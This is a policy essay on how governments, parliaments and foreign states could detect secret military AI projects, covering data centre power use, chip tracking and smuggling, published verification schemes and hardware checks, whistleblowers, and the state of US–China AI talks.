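An AI data centre draws a lot of power day and night, unlike an office or a shop. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A well-funded agency could investigate the larger ones individually, but probably not the smaller ones. These figures also leave out other sites that run around the clock, such as chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified.

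Koopmanschap and Barten treat power monitoring as needing the electricity company's cooperation. Wasil and colleagues class it as a method that needs no consent, because a foreign state could obtain the data by espionage. Both descriptions are reasonable, but for different observers. A parliamentary committee could ask its own country's electricity company for the records, while a foreign government would usually have to steal them.

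### Counting chips, and chips that go missing

The most advanced chips are easier to count when they leave the factory than to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If these firms reported their output, governments would know roughly how many chips existed and who first bought them.

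Epoch AI has used public information to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

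Many of the million chips are probably in ordinary use at companies that have never published their purchases, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling. But a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 each, so the public count cannot rule out a hidden site of that size.

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to more than a dozen countries, but smugglers have sold some to buyers in China. Smuggled chips are hard to count because the paperwork may show them in a country they have since left. Even rare smuggling could supply a military site. A site with 10,000 chips would need about one in every 2,000 of the world's leading AI chips. Controls that kept 99.9 per cent of chips with their declared owners would still lose about 20,000, enough for two such sites.

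Foreign sales records are of little use for chips that a state makes itself. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, uses its own Ascend chips at a data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI still found the site through observation, and estimated in November 2026 that it had 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

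A state could also get chips without smuggling them, because its science ministry could import them openly for universities and later lend them to the army.

### A worked example

Suppose that a state wants to train a model with 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Epoch AI gives the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, the peak is half that, about 9.9 × 10^14. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then:

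10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site draws 14 megawatts. Other estimates are similar. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 megawatts for a site of this size, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 megawatts for ten times as many chips. Epoch AI's allowances for peak cooling would raise the figure towards 17 megawatts. On any of these estimates, the site would draw less than 2 per cent as much power as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI listed at about 946 megawatts in September 2026.

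The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes and compares them with what Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find.

| H100 chips | Power | FLOP in 90 days | How conspicuous is the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 × 10^26 | Very; hiding it would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 × 10^25 | Mostly detectable by satellite if nobody is trying to hide it |
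| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 3 × 10^24 | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 3 × 10^23 | No distinctive outward sign |

A site of 10,000 chips is therefore close to the limit of what public methods can find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think outsiders could confidently rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if the state seriously tried to hide it. They also say nobody has studied deliberate concealment well.

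This calculation shows how visible one particular project would be, but the sizes are a poor guide to military usefulness, and a smaller project would not necessarily be harmless. With better methods, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would now produce a more capable model than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and image-labelling software like Maven's needs far less. A smaller site could also reach the same total by running for longer, or several sites could share the work.

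Late discovery would be more serious for a data centre than it was for nuclear sites, because a data centre can produce results sooner. The United States found Israel's reactor at Dimona at least two years after the digging began. A state that built a data centre in the same time could finish a 90-day training run within months of switching it on. It could then copy the model to other computers, so even destroying the data centre would not eliminate the model.

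### How much have researchers mapped?

Public mapping of AI data centres has grown quickly. Epoch AI's mapping project began with 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, but Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence range runs from 30 to 79 per cent because the world total is not known precisely.

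Koopmanschap and Barten gave a much lower figure in July 2026, saying that the mapped sites contained 15 per cent of the leading AI chips. Epoch AI has added many sites since the data they used. Their figure is also a share of chips rather than of computing capacity, and some chips are much faster than others.

Neither percentage measures how often researchers would find a secret site. Most owners on the map were not hiding their sites, and Epoch AI found many of them through company announcements, news reports or building permits. The project also mainly looks for large sites, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many below 100 megawatts, a threshold seven times the size of the site in the example.

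Coverage is better in the United States than elsewhere, partly because American local governments publish many of their permits. For other countries, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a separate dataset of 775 data centre projects in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining permits, electricity use, job advertisements and satellite images, much as banks combine several signs of money laundering. This could help find unannounced data centres. But any commercial data centre would produce most of the same signs, so finding several of them is weak evidence that a site is military.

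### What states could check by agreement

States could learn much more if they agreed to let others check. No agreement to limit AI training exists, but researchers have worked out how one might operate. The 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need:

- A state could use five by itself: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
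- Three need access, to data centres, chip factories or AI developers.
- Two need special hardware. Chips would report either their location or any forbidden use.

Wasil and colleagues thought that several imperfect methods could cover one another's gaps. Later papers rely less on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart, whose report became widely available in June 2025, recommend tracking chips from the factory. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to find and that several small ones could train a model together. They add that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would limit and that few companies make them.

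Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of tracking AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin at once, but states would have to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, servers around the world could exchange signals with each chip and work out roughly where it is from how long the signals take. This would be less intrusive, but each chip would need a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably need better security first.

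In July 2025 Baker and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in a RAND working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. States would declare their large groups of chips and how they were used. Inspectors would have to check that the declared uses were true and within the rules, and that nothing was missing from the declarations.

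A state might use declared chips for undeclared work, or it might have chips that it had not declared. Those chips could be in a secret building or in part of a publicly known data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each would check for both kinds of omission and for false declarations, so that one layer could fail without leaving a gap. The table describes how each layer could deal with undeclared chips.

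| Layer | How it could deal with undeclared chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chips refuse to do forbidden work, wherever they are | Experts have repeatedly broken such features, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Sealed servers use them to recognise and refuse forbidden work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
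| Sensors such as power meters, with separate computers to analyse the readings | Inspectors also follow a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction | The readings are imprecise, and existing chips are harder to trace |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the site | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Staff reveal the site by accident or give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
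| National intelligence | Spies, hacking or intercepted messages reveal the site | Other states may not be able to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible ways to deal with every problem they identified, but many of the technical devices do not exist yet or need much more testing. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner, but they are the least suited to detecting a small project. An AI team as small as France's first bomb bureau might have few people who knew enough to report it, and that number could fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

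Satellite images, open sources, supplier information, financial audits and searches for undeclared sites play only a supplementary role in the scheme. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could evade them. The methods would still make hiding more expensive and force the state to involve more people, any of whom might talk. Wasil and colleagues had given satellites and financial data a larger role, but warned that these methods had important limits. The two groups disagree mostly about how much an agreement could depend on such methods.

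### A limit of 16 chips

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in total.

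The example training run, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be thirty times the draft's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three other proposals that set limits. One would also ban the run, because its limit is 10^25 FLOP. The other two would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, but would require a licence for this one.

The limit of 16 chips roughly fits the draft's limits on training, though it looks extremely low. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the lower threshold, 10^22, in under three weeks, so a small group of unmonitored chips could still do some work that was meant to need approval.

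Satellites are unlikely to find 16 chips in an office. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes difficult at a size more than 600 times that limit. The draft therefore relies on sales records, compulsory reports, inspections and intelligence to find existing chips at the start, and on tracking every new chip. If tracking worked perfectly, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, but even that search would be difficult because about a million chips are hard to account for.

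A limit on training would also leave many military uses unrestricted, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Open Source Intelligence (OSINT) for AI Loss of Control Detection* (2026) put the minimum for running a leading model at 8 to 16 chips in a standard arrangement, and at 72 or more for a type of large model that divides its work among specialised parts. An army could therefore run some capable models within the draft's limit.

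### Why a state may not need to hide the building

A state may not need to hide the data centre, because a large data centre usually reveals only that somebody is doing a lot of computing. Even when Epoch AI knows a site's owner and capacity, it often cannot find out who uses it, because AI companies and the firms that rent them computers keep many of their contracts secret. An army that rented computers from a commercial company could be equally hard to identify.

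Commercial data centres used for military work are already potential targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had attacked the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The claim came from a government at war and may not be true. Nobody had hidden the sites, and the dispute was over what they were used for.

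Officials who wanted to start a programme before ministers had decided on one would have even less reason to build a data centre in secret. A 14-megawatt site would cost about $420 million, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs. That is probably above the £250 million threshold at which Britain's defence ministry has agreed to tell the Public Accounts Committee about a secret project. Somebody would also have to approve the land and the electricity connection. The officials could instead rent 10,000 chips for 90 days, which would be invoiced as computing and cost about $54 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour.

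## What would reveal a project that uses known computers?

Suppose a dozen officers and engineers want software that marks targets. They download an open AI model, rent chips from a commercial company and train the model further on military images. If eight H100 chips were enough, renting them for 90 days at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $43,000, which a unit could pay from its ordinary computing budget. The chips are already in a publicly known data centre, so satellite images would show nothing new.

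The remaining evidence is mostly in records and in people's memories. A parliament or an auditor can demand papers from its own government, but has to know roughly what to ask for. A foreign state usually cannot, so it has to rely on what it can read, watch or steal.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What a parliament or auditor at home could do | What a foreign state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | The purchasing office and the supplier | Ask for the specification, the invoices and the internal request | Read published notices |
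| Job advertisements | The unit, its contractors and recruitment sites | Ask what each post is for | Read the advertisements |
| Career moves and publications | Employers, universities and the researchers | Ask for a list of staff on loan to the defence ministry | Follow publications and public career profiles |
| Usage records | The company that rents out the chips or runs the model, or the army itself | Order the ministry to produce them | Order them from a company under its own laws; otherwise spy |
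| Tests and exercises | The armed forces and the test range | Ask for test plans and results | Watch the range; attend an ally's exercise |
| Inside knowledge | The team, its lawyers and its suppliers | Hear witnesses and protect them | Recruit a source or offer asylum |

### Contracts, job advertisements and test ranges

Reporters could follow much of Project Maven's growth through its contracts, but this small team would leave less evidence. An army with a standing agreement for cloud computing does not sign a new contract each time a unit rents chips, so an auditor might see only a line for computing on a large invoice. The internal request for the chips would be more useful, because it may name a unit and a purpose. A parliament could also require the defence ministry to keep a list of every unit that uses AI chips or models, with a sentence on what each uses them for. Officials could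 write vague entries, but a false entry would be evidence against them later.

Job advertisements are easy to obtain. One that requires a security clearance and experience with both image recognition and a particular missile reveals more about a project than an invoice for computing does. However, an army can staff a team of a dozen without advertising, by transferring people it already employs.

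Engineers can test target-marking software indoors on recorded video. They need a test range only when they connect it to a drone or a launcher. At that point more people see the work, and the authorities may have to announce an airspace closure. A foreign satellite might photograph the drone, but the photograph could not show whether a person or a program had chosen the target. An auditor with the right clearance could ask for the test plan, which would specify this. By this stage, though, the project would be well past the period when officials are most likely to be acting alone.

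### Researchers who move or stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He correctly took this as a sign of secret work on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

An intelligence agency could look for the same sign in AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to the most advanced AI research, although different definitions give anything from thousands to tens of millions. An agency could follow a few thousand careers fairly closely and use financial intelligence to look for unusual hiring. Nuclear inspectors already read scientific literature systematically, and Scher thinks AI inspectors could easily do the same.

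But a gap in someone's publications means less than it did in 1942, because AI companies keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, and a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one. This evidence is also better suited to finding an attempt to build a new leading model than an attempt to adapt an existing one, because adapting a model takes competent engineers, and there is no list of them to check.

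### What the computing company knows

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. If it also runs the model, it may be able to see what users ask for. Many AI companies use automatic classifiers to spot prohibited uses of their models, and cloud companies offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. So a company can sometimes recognise a kind of work without a person reading the data. Distinguishing military from civilian image labelling would be much harder, because the computation is nearly the same.

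Usage records are the main exception to the rule that a foreign state cannot demand anything. If an army rents computers from a foreign company, that company's government may be able to order it to hand over the records, though the army's parliament may not be able to. New export rules may lead companies to keep better records. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing. A rental company would struggle to obey such limits without checking who its customers are.

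When the army runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it holds the only logs, if any exist. Scher proposes that organisations doing sensitive AI research keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and hand over a selection on request. Inspectors could compare these records with what the organisation has visibly produced. This gives weaker evidence than an on-site auditor, but organisations would probably accept it more readily. A defence ministry could require the same of its own units without waiting for a treaty.

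### People who come forward

Every part of this evidence is easier to find with help from an insider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check what AI developers do, along with audits, software records and special hardware. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list for finding secret projects, and suggests three ways to encourage them:

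- Governments would set up secure channels, including anonymous ones.
- They would pay rewards. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- They would promise asylum to informants from abroad and to their families.

Rewards paid as a share of a fine would have to be adjusted for a military project, because a government that catches its own army breaking a rule doesn't collect a fine. Offering asylum is mainly useful to a foreign state. For a parliament at home, the more urgent problem is that the law gives only narrow protection to people who report secret work.

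A team of twelve also has few potential informants, and they may all assume that a minister approved the work. Scher notes that in 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered all the agency's employees to report any activities outside its charter. Scher suggests that world leaders could make similar declarations against secret AI projects, partly to reassure rivals. Such an order seems even better suited to work that officials have begun by themselves. It gives employees a reason to ask who authorised a project, and their reports would go to a leader who may not know about it and has the power to stop it. It would not help against a secret programme that the same leader had ordered.

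Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to interview staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. He also lists lie detectors, but would use the results only as a reason to investigate further. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

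### Is AI research harder to detect than a weapons programme?

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind the draft treaty with a 16-chip limit. In a paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance research, he starts from that draft and examines how governments could check that others were obeying limits on AI research. He lists 28 measures in four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
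|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automatic review of code, resident auditors, signed statements from several employees, advance registration of research plans |
| Chips that inspectors have located | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, automatic checks on what people use models for |
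| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping models that could do AI research from being built or spreading |

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. The only physically conspicuous things it needs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. He cites Barnett's analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Someone making a nuclear bomb, by contrast, eventually has to handle plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can find particles of either on a cloth used to wipe surfaces.

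He also expects AI systems to do much of the research soon. An intelligence agency that looks for experts would then have fewer people to follow.

Other factors make detection easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure an idea works at scale need more chips. They also tend to leave notes and code that a search could find. If governments made the research a crime, most people would stop. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He is unsure how easy it would be to check compliance with such a ban. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and automatic checks to work best in organisations that have declared themselves.

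The paper is about research that makes the most advanced models more capable. A team that adapts an existing model to mark targets might not break a rule on such research, so even perfect monitoring might correctly report no violation. The argument about detection still applies to this team, probably more strongly, because the team needs neither scarce experts nor large experiments.

### How inspectors could check a declared data centre

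In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated how well states could verify various agreements on AI. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rated the prospects as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort.

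Under their scheme for data centres, states would install simple devices, built only for checking, in the data centres that an agreement covers. They would also set up a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. Programs there could examine the records and report whether the owner had kept the rules, without showing anyone the contents.

A proposal from April 2026 works out one piece of this in detail. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want to record all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without letting inspectors read it:

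1. A device on each outside connection calculates a "hash" of the passing data. This is a short code that works like a fingerprint, since even a small change to the data would give a different code.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later the inspectors choose some hashes and ask for the data behind them. The owner sends it to a secure facility, where a program checks that it matches the hashes and fits the work the owner declared.
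4. If the owner cannot supply matching data, or the data does not fit, the inspectors know that something is wrong.

The computers' owner commits to a record before knowing which parts the inspectors will ask about. Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side monitor what the other's equipment sends.

The device has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, and that the method could work for sites with more than 100,000 chips. Security specialists would still need to test the device, and somebody would have to guard the building to make sure no connections went unrecorded. The method does not determine whether the recorded work was allowed, and it does not cover undeclared computers.

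Experts disagree about how soon states could rely on hardware for this kind of checking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

If the company that rented chips to the target-marking team had installed such a device, inspectors could later ask for the data behind the team's work, provided the agreement let them ask about a military customer.

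### Why states want military sites exempt

States have good reasons to keep inspectors away from military computing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A rival could use all of this in a war. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

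Daley compares two older technologies to show when military use is hardest to detect. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so states can count them from a distance. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector has to go inside a working factory to find out which. A data centre is as visible as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's, because the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and an army.

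If only military sites were exempt from inspection, a team that rented commercial chips could still be inspected. An exemption for military uses would cover the team wherever it worked, and a company could refuse to answer questions about any military customer. Espionage is a much weaker objection to auditors from the country's own government, so a state could exempt its army from foreign inspection and still let its own auditors inspect it.

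Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a possible compromise in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Chips with a built-in checking processor could run in a military data centre with no outside connection, and only a short statement that the army had kept the rules would leave the building. The statement would not cover other data centres. Aarne and Petrie also consider putting such chips in drones, to show that a person has to approve an attack, but call the idea quite speculative. Nobody yet knows how to turn such a promise into a rule that a chip can check.

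According to Daley, better monitoring may even make agreement harder. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rivals with doubts. Politicians who dislike the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and this increases the fear of spying. He suggests designing the checks so that the inspected state can confirm exactly what inspectors have collected and kept. He says it is conjecture whether this would work against another state's intelligence service.

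### Should rules cover only what states can check?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley stresses that neither came from a technical expert.

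They did not agree, and the treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect by itself. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Each country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground.

People who want rules to cover only what states can check can point out that the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that signed it, without requiring anyone to admit an inspector. They can also argue that a rule nobody can check restrains honest states more than dishonest ones and turns every suspicion into a dispute that no evidence can settle. On this view, an AI agreement should begin with something like the arrangement Daley examines, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Such runs need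 chips, power and coordination, so they leave evidence before the model is ready.

The objection is that such an agreement would leave the most worrying work untouched, as the test ban did. An army can adapt a model for targeting without a large training run and use the result immediately. Daley accepts that computing power is only an indirect sign of what a model can do, and that it will become less reliable as methods improve.

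The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that rules can have some effect without checks by other states, which both arguments assume are necessary. It had no inspectors and did not stop the Soviet programme, but its wording gave a State Department official grounds to object to the CIA's model germ bomb. A rule that other states cannot check is therefore of little use against leaders who have decided to break it, but it may be more useful against officials who have started a programme without their leaders' approval, since lawyers, auditors and potential whistleblowers inside the government can appeal to it.

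### Could a company keep advanced AI secret?

The work might also begin inside a company. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company could keep the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for months. By AGI it meant a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. The group guessed that companies usually announce an important new capability three to nine months after they first have it. It expected them to wait longer to announce AGI, because they would fear competitors, public anger and being shut down.

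Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know about the system. The project expected them to tell the American president too, since he might otherwise learn of it from a whistleblower and stop the work. It compared this secrecy with that of the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. If this is right, a foreign intelligence service could learn of such a system before the legislature in the company's own country did.

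The three-to-nine-month figure is a guess with no data behind it. AI Futures Project also concedes that secrecy would be harder if a system had to learn from millions of customers. The scenario differs from the nuclear cases because a head of government would know early. But in the scenario, officials who learned of the system could arrange to use it before any legislator could ask about it.

The project wants companies to report publicly once their internal models reach agreed scores on standard tests, to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models, and to publish their reasons for thinking the work is safe. These duties would reveal what a company's models could do, though not necessarily who was using them or for what.

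### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have not announced any way to check each other's conduct. After Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would take place in November.

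Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. A government also cannot warn the other side about projects it does not know exist.

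Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, a broader and vaguer aim. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

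As Bessent described it, the agreement would not affect software that proposes targets for a person to approve, so both Maven and the imagined team could continue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
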